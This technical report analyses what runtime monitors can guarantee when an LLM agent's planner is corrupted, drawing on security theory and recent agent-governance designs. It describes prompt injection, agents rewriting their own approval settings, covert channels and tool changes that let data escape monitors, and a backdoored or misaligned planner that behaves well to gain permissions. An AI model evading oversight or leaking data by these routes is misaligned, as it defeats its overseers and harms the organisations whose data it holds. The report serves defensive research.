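# What runtime monitoring can guarantee when an AI agent's planning is corrupted: theorems, formal verification and trusted execution

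## Planners, monitors and the ways each can be corrupted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It can open files, query databases, send messages and change records, often without a person approving each step. Runtime monitoring means watching an agent from outside the model while it works and, in many designs, stopping actions that break a rule. Computer scientists have studied how to do this for ordinary programs since the 1970s. The newer difficulty is that a language model takes in text from strangers and may act on it, so the component that decides what to do next can go wrong during a task without any fault in its code. What a monitor can guarantee depends on what it can observe, what went wrong, and which rule it has to enforce.

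### From request to effect

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a report for a colleague in the same organisation. The request enters the model's context (the text from which it generates its next output) alongside standing instructions from whoever set the agent up. The model forms a plan, which may be an explicit list of steps or only implicit in what it writes next. It then names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as a file-reading tool and a file path. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model plans again from the updated context. In one of these rounds, the agent opens a confidential document, D, for background. In the last round, it calls an email tool with a recipient and a body, and the software sends the message.

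The *planner* is the part of the agent that decides which actions to take, in this case the model. A message it sends is an *effect*, a change in the world outside the planner. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) puts separate components between the planner and its effects. The planner only proposes actions, and a gateway allows or denies them. An effector holds the only credentials that can make a lasting change, and a recorder keeps a signed log. If the planner could also execute actions and log them, a corrupted planner would be writing the record of its own run.

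Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides the agent loop more finely, into seven points where outside software could intervene: plan formation, content retrieval, tool choice, argument generation, action commitment, output return, and sealing of the log entry. For email, commitment matters most, because until then a monitor can simply refuse the call, whereas a sent email can't be unsent and someone has to repair the damage. Tallam rates plan formation as the most powerful point, because a monitor there could judge a whole sequence of actions before any of them happens, but few agent runtimes expose it to outside software, while all of them expose the tool call.

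### Where an observer can stand

A *monitor* is any component outside the planner that observes the agent while it runs, whether or not it can also block actions. The *trace* is the sequence of actions and events that the monitor can observe in one run. The monitor's position determines what the trace contains.

The planner's written reasoning is the earliest place a monitor can look. It might show an intention to forward D before the agent has used the email tool. But an agent doesn't have to follow what it has written. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that, on ordinary benchmark tasks, an agent may commit to a structured plan and then depart from it. Having the model declare one of four planning modes, and running each mode with an executor built for it, closed much of the gap between plan and execution. Without such a mechanism, a monitor that reads plans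 can raise alarms about steps that never happen and miss steps that the agent never wrote down. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for carrying security information between an agent's components, accordingly gives the planner's explanations no authority.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) places its monitor at the tool-call boundary, where firmer evidence is available. The monitor can inspect the email tool, the recipient and the body before a message is sent, but not the reason for the call. A request to send a message looks the same whether the employee wanted it or a sentence buried in a document prompted it.

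An agent can cause some effects without making a tool call that the monitor recognises. If it is allowed to run code, it can write a script that opens its own network connection, which only a monitor in the operating system or on the network will catch. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, recommends containers, filters on system calls, and no network access for code by default. *AgentKernel* (2026) relies partly on eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the Linux kernel. Monitors at these levels can detect more of what an agent does, but it is harder to tell what those actions mean. For example, a summary of D and a lunch invitation may both appear as encrypted bytes sent to a mail server.

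An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can also compromise any of these observers running on it. *Parallax* (2026) provides partial separation. It runs the agent and the engine that executes its actions in two processes with no shared memory, and gives the agent's process no power to execute anything. Putting the monitor on a separate machine goes further, because an attacker who controls the agent's host no longer controls the monitor as well. But a remote monitor has only the information that reaches it, so it can guarantee something about effects only if every effect has to pass through it or through a component that reliably reports to it.

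### Three sources of corruption

The most familiar source is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), similar to the one above, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent obeys a line in the email telling it to forward all files to an attacker. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security), attribute the weakness to how models take input. Models receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text they process), and no mechanism marks some tokens as more privileged than others.

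An attacker can manipulate an agent's decision without giving it an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* also covers judgement manipulation, in which wording irrelevant to the task shifts a decision, such as the score that a reviewing agent gives a paper. The agent's decision, *J(q, d)*, is a function of the user's query *q* and the untrusted data *d*, and it must depend only on the parts of *d* that are relevant to the task. This requirement is hard to monitor because someone must first specify which parts are relevant, and a filter that looks for commands will miss the manipulation because it contains none.

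Altered memory or configuration can outlast the text that caused it. For example, an agent might save a sentence injected by a web page as a note, then act on the note a week later in a session that contains no hostile page. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends treating each memory write as a security decision. It advises recording where each entry came from, stopping untrusted content from creating entries that grant permissions, and authorising consequential actions again when the agent retrieves a memory.

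Settings are a worse case, because they may govern the monitor as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes an agent that can change its own settings, including which commands run without approval. Revoking automatic approval for a dangerous command doesn't help, because the agent can edit the settings to restore it. The fix is to block the agent from changing settings as soon as it first reads untrusted data, and to turn off automatic approval at the same time, since an earlier step of the plan may have turned it on for innocent reasons.

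The remaining source of corruption is the model itself. Someone may have planted a backdoor in its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or training may have left it with aims that its developers did not intend. In either case, there may be no foreign text to find and no tampered file to restore. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing large populations of agents, has to assume that model providers are honest on this point. It explains that if several agents check one another's work but all run on the same compromised model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated and the extra checkers add almost nothing. A monitor built on the planner's own model has the same problem. *AgentCity* spreads the work over several providers, which helps against one bad provider but not against a fault that they all share.

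Rhodes and Kang write that inputs can corrupt a planner with no observable change in the planner itself, so containment has to happen between the proposed action and its effect. This is a premise of their design, and they do not test it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a planner's text and behaviour reveal corruption, and the answer may well differ between a planted sentence and a backdoor. The argument for containment holds either way, because even a detector that usually works will miss some cases.

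### Two meanings of "reasoning plane"

In engineering, a plane is a layer of a system that does one kind of job. Tallam defines the "reasoning plane" as a component that rules on the agent's proposed actions, not the layer where the agent does its thinking. For each proposed action, it evaluates a tuple ⟨*p*, *π*, *s*, *h*⟩, where *p* is the chain of people and agents on whose authority the action rests, *π* is the agent's current plan, *s* is the session state and *h* is the history of earlier decisions. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the ruling.

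Tallam's description of the reasoning plane is slightly inconsistent. The section introducing the architecture says intent "is formed" there, but in the formal definition the reasoning plane judges intent the agent has already formed. The difference affects what a compromise means. If the reasoning plane is the agent's planning, a malicious email the agent reads could compromise it, and a good monitor should still work. Under the formal definition, a compromise gives the attacker control of every decision the monitor makes. Tallam calls this catastrophic and assumes in the threat model that it does not happen.

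Other designs make the same division under different names. Rhodes and Kang have a "Planning" plane that proposes actions and an "Enforcement" plane that rules on them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts the model in a "probabilistic plane" and permissions and approvals in a deterministic one. For all of them, this report uses *planner* to mean the agent's own planning and *decision point* to mean the part of a monitor that applies a policy to a proposed action and decides whether to allow or deny it.

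### Detecting, preventing and recording

A monitor detects a harmful action or a corrupted planner when it flags a problem, though the flag may be late or mistaken. To prevent an action, the monitor must sit in the action's path and block it before it takes effect. Either can happen without the other. A flat ban on external email can stop a leak without any check on whether the planner is corrupted. An alarm raised an hour after the message was sent detects the leak too late to prevent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) does not count a prohibited action as a violation if the system blocked it before execution, so by that standard an agent with a thoroughly corrupted planner can still be secure.

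Recording a planner's steps provides evidence for later review. In *Intent Contracts* (2026), the planner never writes a tool call. It describes a step, by default in at most 100 words and without command lines, and a separate trusted model turns the description into a call. Software logs each accepted description before the call is made, so the log holds everything the planner contributed to the call. The log does not establish that the step was right, because the trusted model can compare the step with what the user said but cannot check that the planner named the file the user meant.

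### The reference monitor and what it rests on

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, set out three conditions that a monitor must meet before anyone can base a guarantee on it. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might be hostile and able to write programs. Such a user already has legitimate access to the machine, as a corrupted planner does. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells.

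- Nobody can tamper with it. If an attacker can change the check, passing the check means nothing.
- The system always invokes it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the other two conditions itself.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

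Anderson showed how monitoring failed on the Honeywell 635. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. So the system did not always invoke the monitor. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor created a different problem, because nobody could completely analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

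A decision point that sees an agent's tool calls but not the scripts it runs does not check everything, and one whose settings the agent can edit is open to tampering. A language model used as the decision point does not meet the requirement that a monitor be analysable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy, and compares this to building memory protection on a hardware bit that works only with some probability. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts a monitor spread over network proxies and tool gateways, provided that together they catch every security-relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them.

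The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Designers of agent monitors try to keep the planner out of it. In *CONTINUITY*, the attacker can make the planner emit any operation or explanation, but a proposed action remains data until a deterministic verifier admits it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists the host operating system, the sandbox, the reference monitor and the policy as part of the base. The policy is easy to forget, but Rhodes and Kang concede that a contract that authorises harmful actions yields a harmful run that passes every check.

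*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of one, meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what it must or must not do. Anderson already wanted both a proof that the model of the system was secure and a demonstration that the built system matched the model. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent submits a proof with its tool call, and the tool runs only if a checker accepts the proof and the system snapshot the proof relies on is recent enough.

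A *trusted execution environment* is an area that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. This protection is relevant to Anderson's requirement that nobody tamper with the monitor. *Attestation*, a signed statement rooted in the hardware, lets an outsider learn which software the environment loaded. Rhodes and Kang observe that an attested environment can still carry out an unauthorised sequence of actions.

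### Three policies for one agent

The agent that must summarise the report has read D and can send email. An email is external if it goes to an address outside the organisation. The colleague's address is inside it. Three policies might apply.

- P1: no external email after reading D.
- P2: external email reveals nothing about D.
- P3: the requested summary is eventually delivered.

P1 concerns the order of two events that a monitor at the tool-call boundary can see, so the monitor needs a memory of earlier calls. Tallam describes a read-then-send attack in which reading and sending are each permitted and only the sequence is forbidden. A decision point that judges each call separately will allow it. The monitor's memory also has to last as long as the agent's. If the agent saves notes on D and the monitor starts a new session with an empty record, the agent can email those notes to a stranger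 without the monitor detecting a breach of P1.

P2 is closer to what the organisation cares about. It permits the harmless lunch invitation that P1 forbids, and it forbids paraphrasing D or disclosing a single revealing figure from it, which no list of forbidden words can fully capture. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks where each argument of a tool call came from, but even its guarantee does not cover harmful text in the body of an otherwise permitted message. P2 also differs from P1 in kind, because deciding whether a message reveals D requires knowing what the agent would have sent if D's contents had been different, and a single trace does not show that.

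P3 requires something to happen. A monitor that blocks every call satisfies P1 and P2 but leaves the colleague without a summary, and blocking calls cannot make a corrupted planner write one.

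## Theorems on which policies a monitor can enforce

P1, P2 and P3 belong to three classes of rule that computer scientists distinguished long before language-model agents existed. In their theory, the monitored program is a source of traces, and the question is which rules an observer of those traces could enforce. The theory assumes nothing about why the program acts as it does, so it applies equally to corrupted and sound planners.

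### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a *trace* is a finite or infinite sequence of actions. Infinite traces cover programs with no planned end, such as an agent that watches an inbox. A *property* is a rule that each trace satisfies or violates regardless of which other traces the program could have produced.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions of two kinds of property in the 1980s. A *safety property* forbids something bad. Formally, if a trace *σ* breaks the property, *σ* has a finite prefix *σ′* such that every trace beginning with *σ′* breaks it too. P1 is a safety property because the prefix ends at the first external email after the agent has read D, and nothing the agent does later can unsend that email.

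A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. Formally, every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies the property. P3 is a liveness property because, however long the agent has delayed, its next call might still deliver the summary. An observer can therefore never identify a moment when P3 became impossible to satisfy.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Deliver the summary, and email no outsiders after reading D" combines P3 and P1, which need different treatment.

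### What a monitor can enforce by halting the run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and end the run when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far, not the program's text, future steps or possible alternative runs.

Schneider derived three conditions from that description:

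- The monitor judges one run at a time, so the policy must be a property.
- If the monitor rejects a finite trace, it must reject every continuation of that trace. It cannot let a bad prefix pass in the hope that the program will put things right, because the program might stop there.
- If a trace breaks the policy, the monitor must reject it after finitely many steps.

If a trace breaks the policy, then by the last condition the monitor rejects some finite prefix of it, and by the condition before that, every continuation of that prefix also breaks the policy. This is the definition of a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce P3, because an empty run contains no summary. The monitor would have to reject the run before the agent made its first call, and would therefore also reject every run that later delivers a summary.

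The converse of the theorem is false, since Schneider gave a safety property that no such monitor can enforce (it involves a clock and is discussed below). The theorem has two useful consequences. Several monitors in a row enforce all their policies at once, so an organisation can write many small rules instead of one large one. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces every policy that the stricter one implies, and the strictest policy forbids every run.

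### An automaton for P1

Schneider expresses each of these policies as a *security automaton*, a machine with a set of states and a list of the actions that move it from one state to another. If the current state has no transition for the next action, the monitor stops the run. His opening example, "No Send after FileRead", is almost the same as P1.

The automaton for P1 needs two states, *clean* and *read*, and starts in *clean*. Reading D moves it to *read*, and any other action leaves it in *clean*. Once in *read*, it stays there on every action except an external email, for which it has no transition. The two traces below contain the same three actions in a different order.

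| Step | Trace 1 | State afterwards | Trace 2 | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a lunch invitation to a supplier | *clean* | Read D | *read* |
| 2 | Read D | *read* | Email the summary to the colleague | *read* |
| 3 | Email the summary to the colleague | *read* | Email a lunch invitation to a supplier | none: the monitor stops the run |

P1 requires only one bit of memory, however long the run. Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit. Schneider gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of its earlier values, but he saw no reason to expect real security policies to need this.

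Agent monitors often refuse a call and let the planner try something else instead of ending the run. Schneider considered this variant and found that giving a monitor this option does not change which policies it can enforce. It does make the monitor less disruptive. In Trace 2, the agent's lunch invitation is blocked, but the agent can carry on with internal work.

The automaton captures the informal rule only if its definition of "external email" covers every way of getting a message out. Schneider warned that a program may have many such channels, some well hidden. An agent could invite an outsider to a calendar event, comment on a shared document or push text to a public code repository. Somebody has to find every channel and add it to the definition. The agent must also be unable to write to the automaton's state, or it could reset *read* to *clean*. Anderson's requirements that the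 system always invoke the monitor and that nobody tamper with it are therefore premises of a theorem.

### Holding back, inserting and rewriting

A monitor that can do more than halt a run can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. Transparency rules out a monitor that satisfies P1 by blocking everything.

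Their more powerful monitors are *edit automata*, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. Suppose a rule requires the agent's next action after any external email to be an entry in an audit register. The trace breaks the rule from the moment the email is sent until the entry is written, so a halting monitor has to stop the email even if the agent was about to write the entry. An edit automaton can hold the email back until the agent attempts its next action, then release both in order if that action is the entry and block the email if it is not.

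Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

An edit automaton still cannot enforce P3, because it takes a step only when the program attempts an action. If a corrupted planner attempts nothing, the automaton outputs nothing and no summary is delivered. In the formal model, a monitor allowed to act unprompted could emit the symbol "deliver the summary", but a real monitor would have to write the summary, which would make it a second planner with all the weaknesses of the first.

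Holding actions back also works less well for agents than in the model, because the model has no return values. An email tool can return "queued" and release the message later, but if the monitor holds back a database query, the planner has no result to continue with.

Another approach is to change the program before it runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider characterised the policies that such rewriting can enforce in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). According to Ligatti and colleagues, earlier work from the same group showed that analysing a program without running it can enforce exactly the properties of programs that an algorithm can decide, and that a monitor that may also read the program's text can enforce strictly more. The class of policies that rewriting can enforce does not match any level of the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems. Hamlen's dissertation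 describes this class as strictly larger than those of all other known approaches combined.

A rewriter can enforce more policies because it also changes what the program would do in runs that never take place. Suppose the agent writes a script that opens D and emails a report to a supplier. A rewriter can make the script open an empty file instead. The report is then the same whatever D contains, as P2 requires. Watching a single run could not have established this. However, a rewriter needs code whose meaning it can determine. It can handle many scripts, but nobody knows how to edit a language model's weights so that its output provably doesn't depend on a document in its context. The rewriter also becomes part of the trusted computing base, as Schneider pointed out.

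### Events that a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider's monitors cannot enforce a deadline under which nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The deadline is a safety property, because a violation happens at an identifiable moment and is final. But the violation is completed by the passing of a second, which no monitor can prevent.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this into the theory by dividing events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones. They then proved a result that runs in both directions. A monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold:

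- Every trace that breaks the policy has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an only observable event.
- An algorithm can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of some compliant trace.
- The empty trace complies.

The first condition matters most. If an event that the monitor cannot stop completes a violation, the monitor would have had to step in earlier, when the run might still have complied, and stopping it then would break transparency. The paper's example is a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units. The monitor has to accept a request followed by three ticks of the clock, because that trace complies. A fourth tick without a delivery then violates the rule, and the monitor cannot stop the clock.

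So "deliver the summary within an hour" is a safety property that no monitor can enforce. Schneider dealt with deadlines by counting steps instead of seconds. A monitor can enforce "make no more than twenty tool calls before delivering the summary" by stopping the agent before its twenty-first call, but this does not get the summary to the colleague.

Basin and colleagues contrast the delivery rule with one that forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the login. P1 is similar. If the employee pastes D into the request, the monitor cannot prevent the planner from reading it, but it can record this and block external email from then on. To enforce P1, the monitor must therefore control sending. If the agent's script opens its own network connection and the monitor detects this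 only from a log, P1 is no longer enforceable and the monitor can only raise an alarm.

Designers can check for this mistake in advance when the policy is written as a finite-state automaton, like the one for P1. Basin and colleagues showed that an algorithm can decide whether a monitor could enforce such a policy, though the problem is computationally hard in general (PSPACE-complete). No algorithm can decide this for automata with an unbounded stack.

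### Why no single trace can settle P2

Suppose D records whether a merger will go ahead, and consider two runs of the same agent.

- In run 1, D records that the merger is on. The agent reads D, then emails a supplier to suggest lunch on Tuesday.
- In run 2, D records that the merger is off. The agent reads D, then emails the supplier to suggest lunch on Thursday.

A supplier who knows the code learns the board's decision. Neither email contains a word of D, and neither trace looks odd.

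No test that examines traces one by one is equivalent to P2, whether a regular expression or a language model carries it out. An agent that always suggests Tuesday complies with P2, and so does one that always suggests Thursday, so a correct test must pass both run 1 (Tuesday) and run 2 (Thursday). But a test of single traces that passes both runs also passes the agent that leaks.

P2 is a case of *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. The messages that an outsider might see must be the same whatever the secret is, with all other inputs fixed. Schneider credits John McLean with the proof that rules about information flow are not properties. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the name *hyperproperty* for a rule on sets of traces. One trace is enough to show a breach of P1. If the planner is deterministic, comparing two traces can show a breach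 of P2. Language models usually sample their output at random, so a difference between two emails may not indicate a breach, and a tester has to compare the ranges of possible output for different secrets.

Blocking can even create a leak. A planner that picks Tuesday or Thursday at random has four possible runs, and the supplier learns nothing from the day. A monitor that blocks Thursday when the merger is on, and Tuesday when it is off, leaves exactly the two runs above, so the day now reveals whether the merger is on. Safety properties don't have this problem, because removing traces from a system that satisfies one can't make the system violate it. A content filter that stops any email resembling D runs a similar risk of leaking, because an attacker could have the agent send a series of guesses about D and learn from which ones fail to arrive.

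### P1 as a stand-in for P2

Schneider observed that monitors described as preventing information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that rules out such flow. P1 can serve as such a policy. If two runs have the same inputs except for D, the planner has the same material in both until the agent reads D, so it can send the same range of emails. After that, the agent sends no external email in either run. An outsider who sees only email therefore learns nothing about D.

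The argument assumes that D reaches the planner only through reads the monitor recognises, and that the outsider sees only email. For the first assumption to hold, the monitor must treat a copy of D under another name, or a colleague's notes on D, as D.

P1 makes the agent less useful. If the agent opened D in the morning, P1 would forbid ordinary correspondence with suppliers all afternoon. An organisation could reduce this loss by starting a fresh agent, with no memory of D, for the outside correspondence. Designs that track which data influenced which argument are meant to recover more of the lost work.

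The assumption about what outsiders see is harder to meet. In 1973, writing on what he called the confinement problem, Butler Lampson described *covert channels*, which are routes for information that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared machine. An agent has many such channels. For example, after reading D, it can look up web pages without violating P1. If an outsider runs the website, each choice between two pages conveys one bit, so ten choices can distinguish 1,024 messages. The timing of requests can also convey information. A monitor can ban web access after the agent reads D, then ban other channels in turn, but each ban prevents more useful work and covers only channels that someone has thought of.

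### Requested effects and real effects

So far, the monitor's trace has been an accurate record of what happened. For an agent, that is a substantial assumption, because a tool call is a request to other software and the software may do more than the call suggests. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write the missing condition as

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*).

Here *a* is the action, Req(*a*) is the set of effects that the monitor has verified the action requests, and Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects the action actually has when it runs in state *S*. The condition requires that the action have no effects beyond those the monitor verified.

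Their theorem follows in one line. The user fixes a ceiling *B*, a set of effects that the agent may never exceed, and at any time *t* the agent holds some authority *P*ₜ within it. The monitor admits an action only if Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ. Then

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*,

and every effect stays under the ceiling. The proof also needs every protected effect to pass through the monitor, and the monitor to be out of the agent's control. If the agent delegates work, the authority it hands over must stay within a ceiling that the user issued.

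Zhang and Zhang also construct a case in which the condition fails. A coding agent is allowed to read a repository, edit its source files and run tests, but it has no network tool. The software around the model then reloads its configuration and gains a network service without notifying the monitor. When the agent asks to run the tests with the output routed to the new service, the monitor classifies the request as a local test and allows it. The monitor applies its rule correctly but uses outdated information about the system, so it will make the same mistake every time the agent repeats the call.

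P1 can fail in the same way without any new tool. If the colleague's mailbox forwards everything to a private address, an email to the colleague requests one internal delivery and causes an external one as well. The automaton stays in *read* and the summary leaves the organisation. (Benchmark experiments have produced real cases of effects escaping a monitor's rules.)

To satisfy the condition, a monitor has to overestimate the effects that a sequence of permitted actions might have, so it will refuse some harmless calls. Permitted actions may include shell commands, so computing the effects exactly would require solving the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Zhang and Zhang list system-call filtering, tool proxies and data-flow tracking as ways to get a sound estimate, but they do not implement any of these or report any measurements.

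Even when the condition holds, the theorem limits each effect separately. Reading D and emailing a supplier may each be within the ceiling, while doing both reveals the merger. For this reason, the authors note that their guarantee is strictly weaker than noninterference.

### Why authorisation cannot establish intent

A monitor might enforce every rule it has and still be unable to determine whether an action was right. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) tries to prove that this is unavoidable. Faramesh is a layer between agents and their tools. It converts each proposal *I* into a standard form, *A* = Canon(*I*), so that two requests for the same email are treated the same even if their fields are ordered differently. A decision function then computes *d* = 𝓑(*A*, *P*, *S*) from the standardised action, the policy *P* and the system's state *S*, and the action runs only if *d* is "permit".

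In Lemma 13.1, Fatmi states that no system that authorises actions at the moment of execution can guarantee correct intent, an accurate match between the action and its meaning in the world, or safe reasoning upstream. The lemma allows two ways around this limit, which are to put an interpreter of meaning inside the trusted computing base or to control the planner's reasoning step by step. Fatmi rejects both because he wants deterministic decisions that an auditor can replay.

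An employee asks one planner to summarise the report and send the summary to a colleague, and it does. Another employee asks a second planner for a summary only for herself, but a line hidden in the report tells the planner to send it to the same colleague, whose mailbox the attacker can read. Both planners emit the same call, with the same recipient and body. *A* and the policy are also the same, and suppose the recorded state is too. Since 𝓑 is a function, it must return the same answer in both cases. If it permits the call, the attack succeeds in the second case, and if it denies the call, it blocks a legitimate request in the first. Redesigning 𝓑 can't solve this, because the information that distinguishes the two cases is not in its inputs.

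That much is sound. The proof sketch leaves a good deal around it informal:

- *Correct intent has no definition.* The companion Lemma 13.2 treats proposals with the same standard form as equivalent, and then argues from a pair that have the same form but are not equivalent. By its own definition no such pair exists. The argument needs a separate notion of correctness on which two equivalent proposals can differ, as the two planners do.
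- *The result depends on what S contains.* If the state includes what the employee asked for, 𝓑 can tell the two planners apart. A record of where the recipient's address came from might do it as well.
- *The sketch asserts that interpretation would destroy determinism.* A rule-based interpreter, or a model with fixed weights and no random sampling, could give repeatable answers. They might be wrong, but an auditor could replay them.
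- *Nothing shows that the two ways out are the only ones.*

The word "undecidability" in the title of Lemma 13.2 is also misleading, because the monitor's problem here is that it lacks the relevant facts. In computer science, the word usually means that no algorithm can answer a question even with all of those facts.

Adding to *S* changes which policies a monitor can enforce, but some remain unenforceable. Suppose both planners receive the same request from the same employee, with the same documents. One sends the summary because the employee asked for it. The other sends it because training left it with aims of its own, and good service now will earn it wider permissions later. No record kept outside the planner can distinguish the two that day. But the email also does no harm that day, and a cap on effects still applies when the planner's behaviour changes. Zhang and Zhang's model likewise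 separates an action's purpose from its effects. It includes a judge of whether an action serves the user's goal, but the proof about effects holds even if that judge is wrong.

### Which results survive any kind of corruption

Schneider's theorem applies to any program, so the automaton for P1 stops the same email whether a hostile web page, a doctored memory entry or a backdoor in the weights prompted it. Zhang and Zhang likewise allow the model, its instructions, its memory, its tools and any code it writes to be hostile. The negative results also hold when the planner is uncorrupted. A monitor cannot determine from a single trace whether P2 holds, make an idle agent satisfy P3 or certify the purpose of a call.

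The source of corruption matters because it can break the theorems' premises. An agent that can edit the monitor's settings removes the isolation that all the positive theorems need, and a silent change of tools breaks the bound on effects, as in the test-runner case. The argument from P1 to P2 is the most fragile because it assumes that the planner has no information about D before the monitored read. Notes saved in an earlier session break that assumption. Training can also break it, because a model trained on D can email the contents to an outsider without opening the file.

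## Proofs that limit what a corrupted planner can do

The theorems about enforceable policies assume that every action passes through the monitor and that the planner cannot tamper with the monitor. Applying them requires building an agent that meets these assumptions, then working out how much harm remains possible. Researchers have attempted this for three kinds of design, which differ most in how far they trust the model. Proof of Execution assumes the attacker controls the planner and uses signed permissions to limit what the planner can do. CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES try to keep untrusted text from steering the planner. The third approach compares an agent under attack with a copy of that agent whose model never obeys an injected instruction.

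### Proof of Execution

In the design by Rhodes and Kang, every run needs a *contract*. It names the person on whose behalf the agent acts, lists the capabilities (kinds of action) the agent may use, and sets a policy version and a period of validity. The gateway, which rules on the planner's proposals, signs each decision. Before making a lasting change, the effector reports it to the recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement. The recorder gives each event a time and a position, and adds a hash of the previous event, a short fingerprint that changes if the event's text changes. Editing an old event therefore breaks the chain of hashes.

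The attacker may control the planner, send crafted requests, replay network traffic, call tools directly and forge records. A program called the validator inspects the finished record. The attacker wins if the validator accepts the record of a run in which something forbidden really happened. Besides the record's format, the validator checks five invariants:

- *I1.* The run starts from one signed permission, under a contract that has neither expired nor been revoked, and every effect descends from that permission.
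- *I2.* Each effect has its own earlier signed decision from the gateway, and that decision covers the capability used.
- *I3.* After the gateway denies an action, nothing further along that branch of the run has an effect.
- *I4.* The hashes, signatures and order of events are consistent.
- *I5a.* Each event matches the inputs declared for replaying it, such as the planner version, the tool definitions and the captured tool responses.

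Rhodes and Kang illustrate this with a request for a share's price performance over two weeks. The planner proposes a price lookup. The gateway confirms that this capability is within scope and signs an "allow" decision. The record of the lookup cites that decision. The validator later finds the decision, verifies the signature and confirms the scope, so I2 holds.

Suppose the planner tries to place an order with a broker. The gateway signs a "deny" decision with an empty scope. If the record shows a trade after that refusal, I3 fails and the validator rejects the run. But if the trade happens and nobody records it, all five invariants can still hold, because the validator checks only the record.

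The soundness theorem deals with that case by giving it a term of its own. In simplified form, it states

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ *c* + *ε*(trace) + *ε*(dependency) + *ε*(clock).

The term *c* covers a forged gateway or recorder signature and two different inputs with the same hash, and it is negligible if the cryptography is sound. The other three terms cover deployment failures: an effect that never reached the record, an undeclared input, which could change the result of a replay, and a recorder clock that ran backwards. The proof shows that every way of winning requires at least one of these cryptographic or deployment failures, then adds up their probabilities. It also assumes that the gateway's and recorder's signing keys are safe.

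Separating the terms helps an auditor find the weak places. But Rhodes and Kang put no numbers on the deployment terms, and an attacker can deliberately exploit the failures those terms describe. If an old service account can still write to the database, a corrupted planner that finds it can use it on every run. The trace term is then close to one, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

A lemma shows that the trace includes every lasting change before it happens if three conditions hold: only the effector's credentials can commit lasting changes, the effector waits for the acknowledgement, and the recorder's key is safe. The theorem assumes that the trace also includes external effects, such as a web request that carries data out in its address. The lemma doesn't cover these, so an organisation has to route them through the gateway by some other means.

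Like Schneider's theorem, the proof assumes nothing about the planner's behaviour, so it covers injection, poisoned memory and backdoors. It covers altered settings only if they belong to the planner, and it does not cover a corrupted gateway or a badly drawn contract. In the share-price illustration, the planner requests four families of capability, the governing software resolves them into thirteen specific ones, and the run uses two. If the contract authorises all thirteen, a corrupted planner could use the other eleven and still produce a valid record. Likewise, a contract that permits internal but not external email keeps D from leaving by email, but it does not block a message that a hidden line prompts the planner to send to the colleague.

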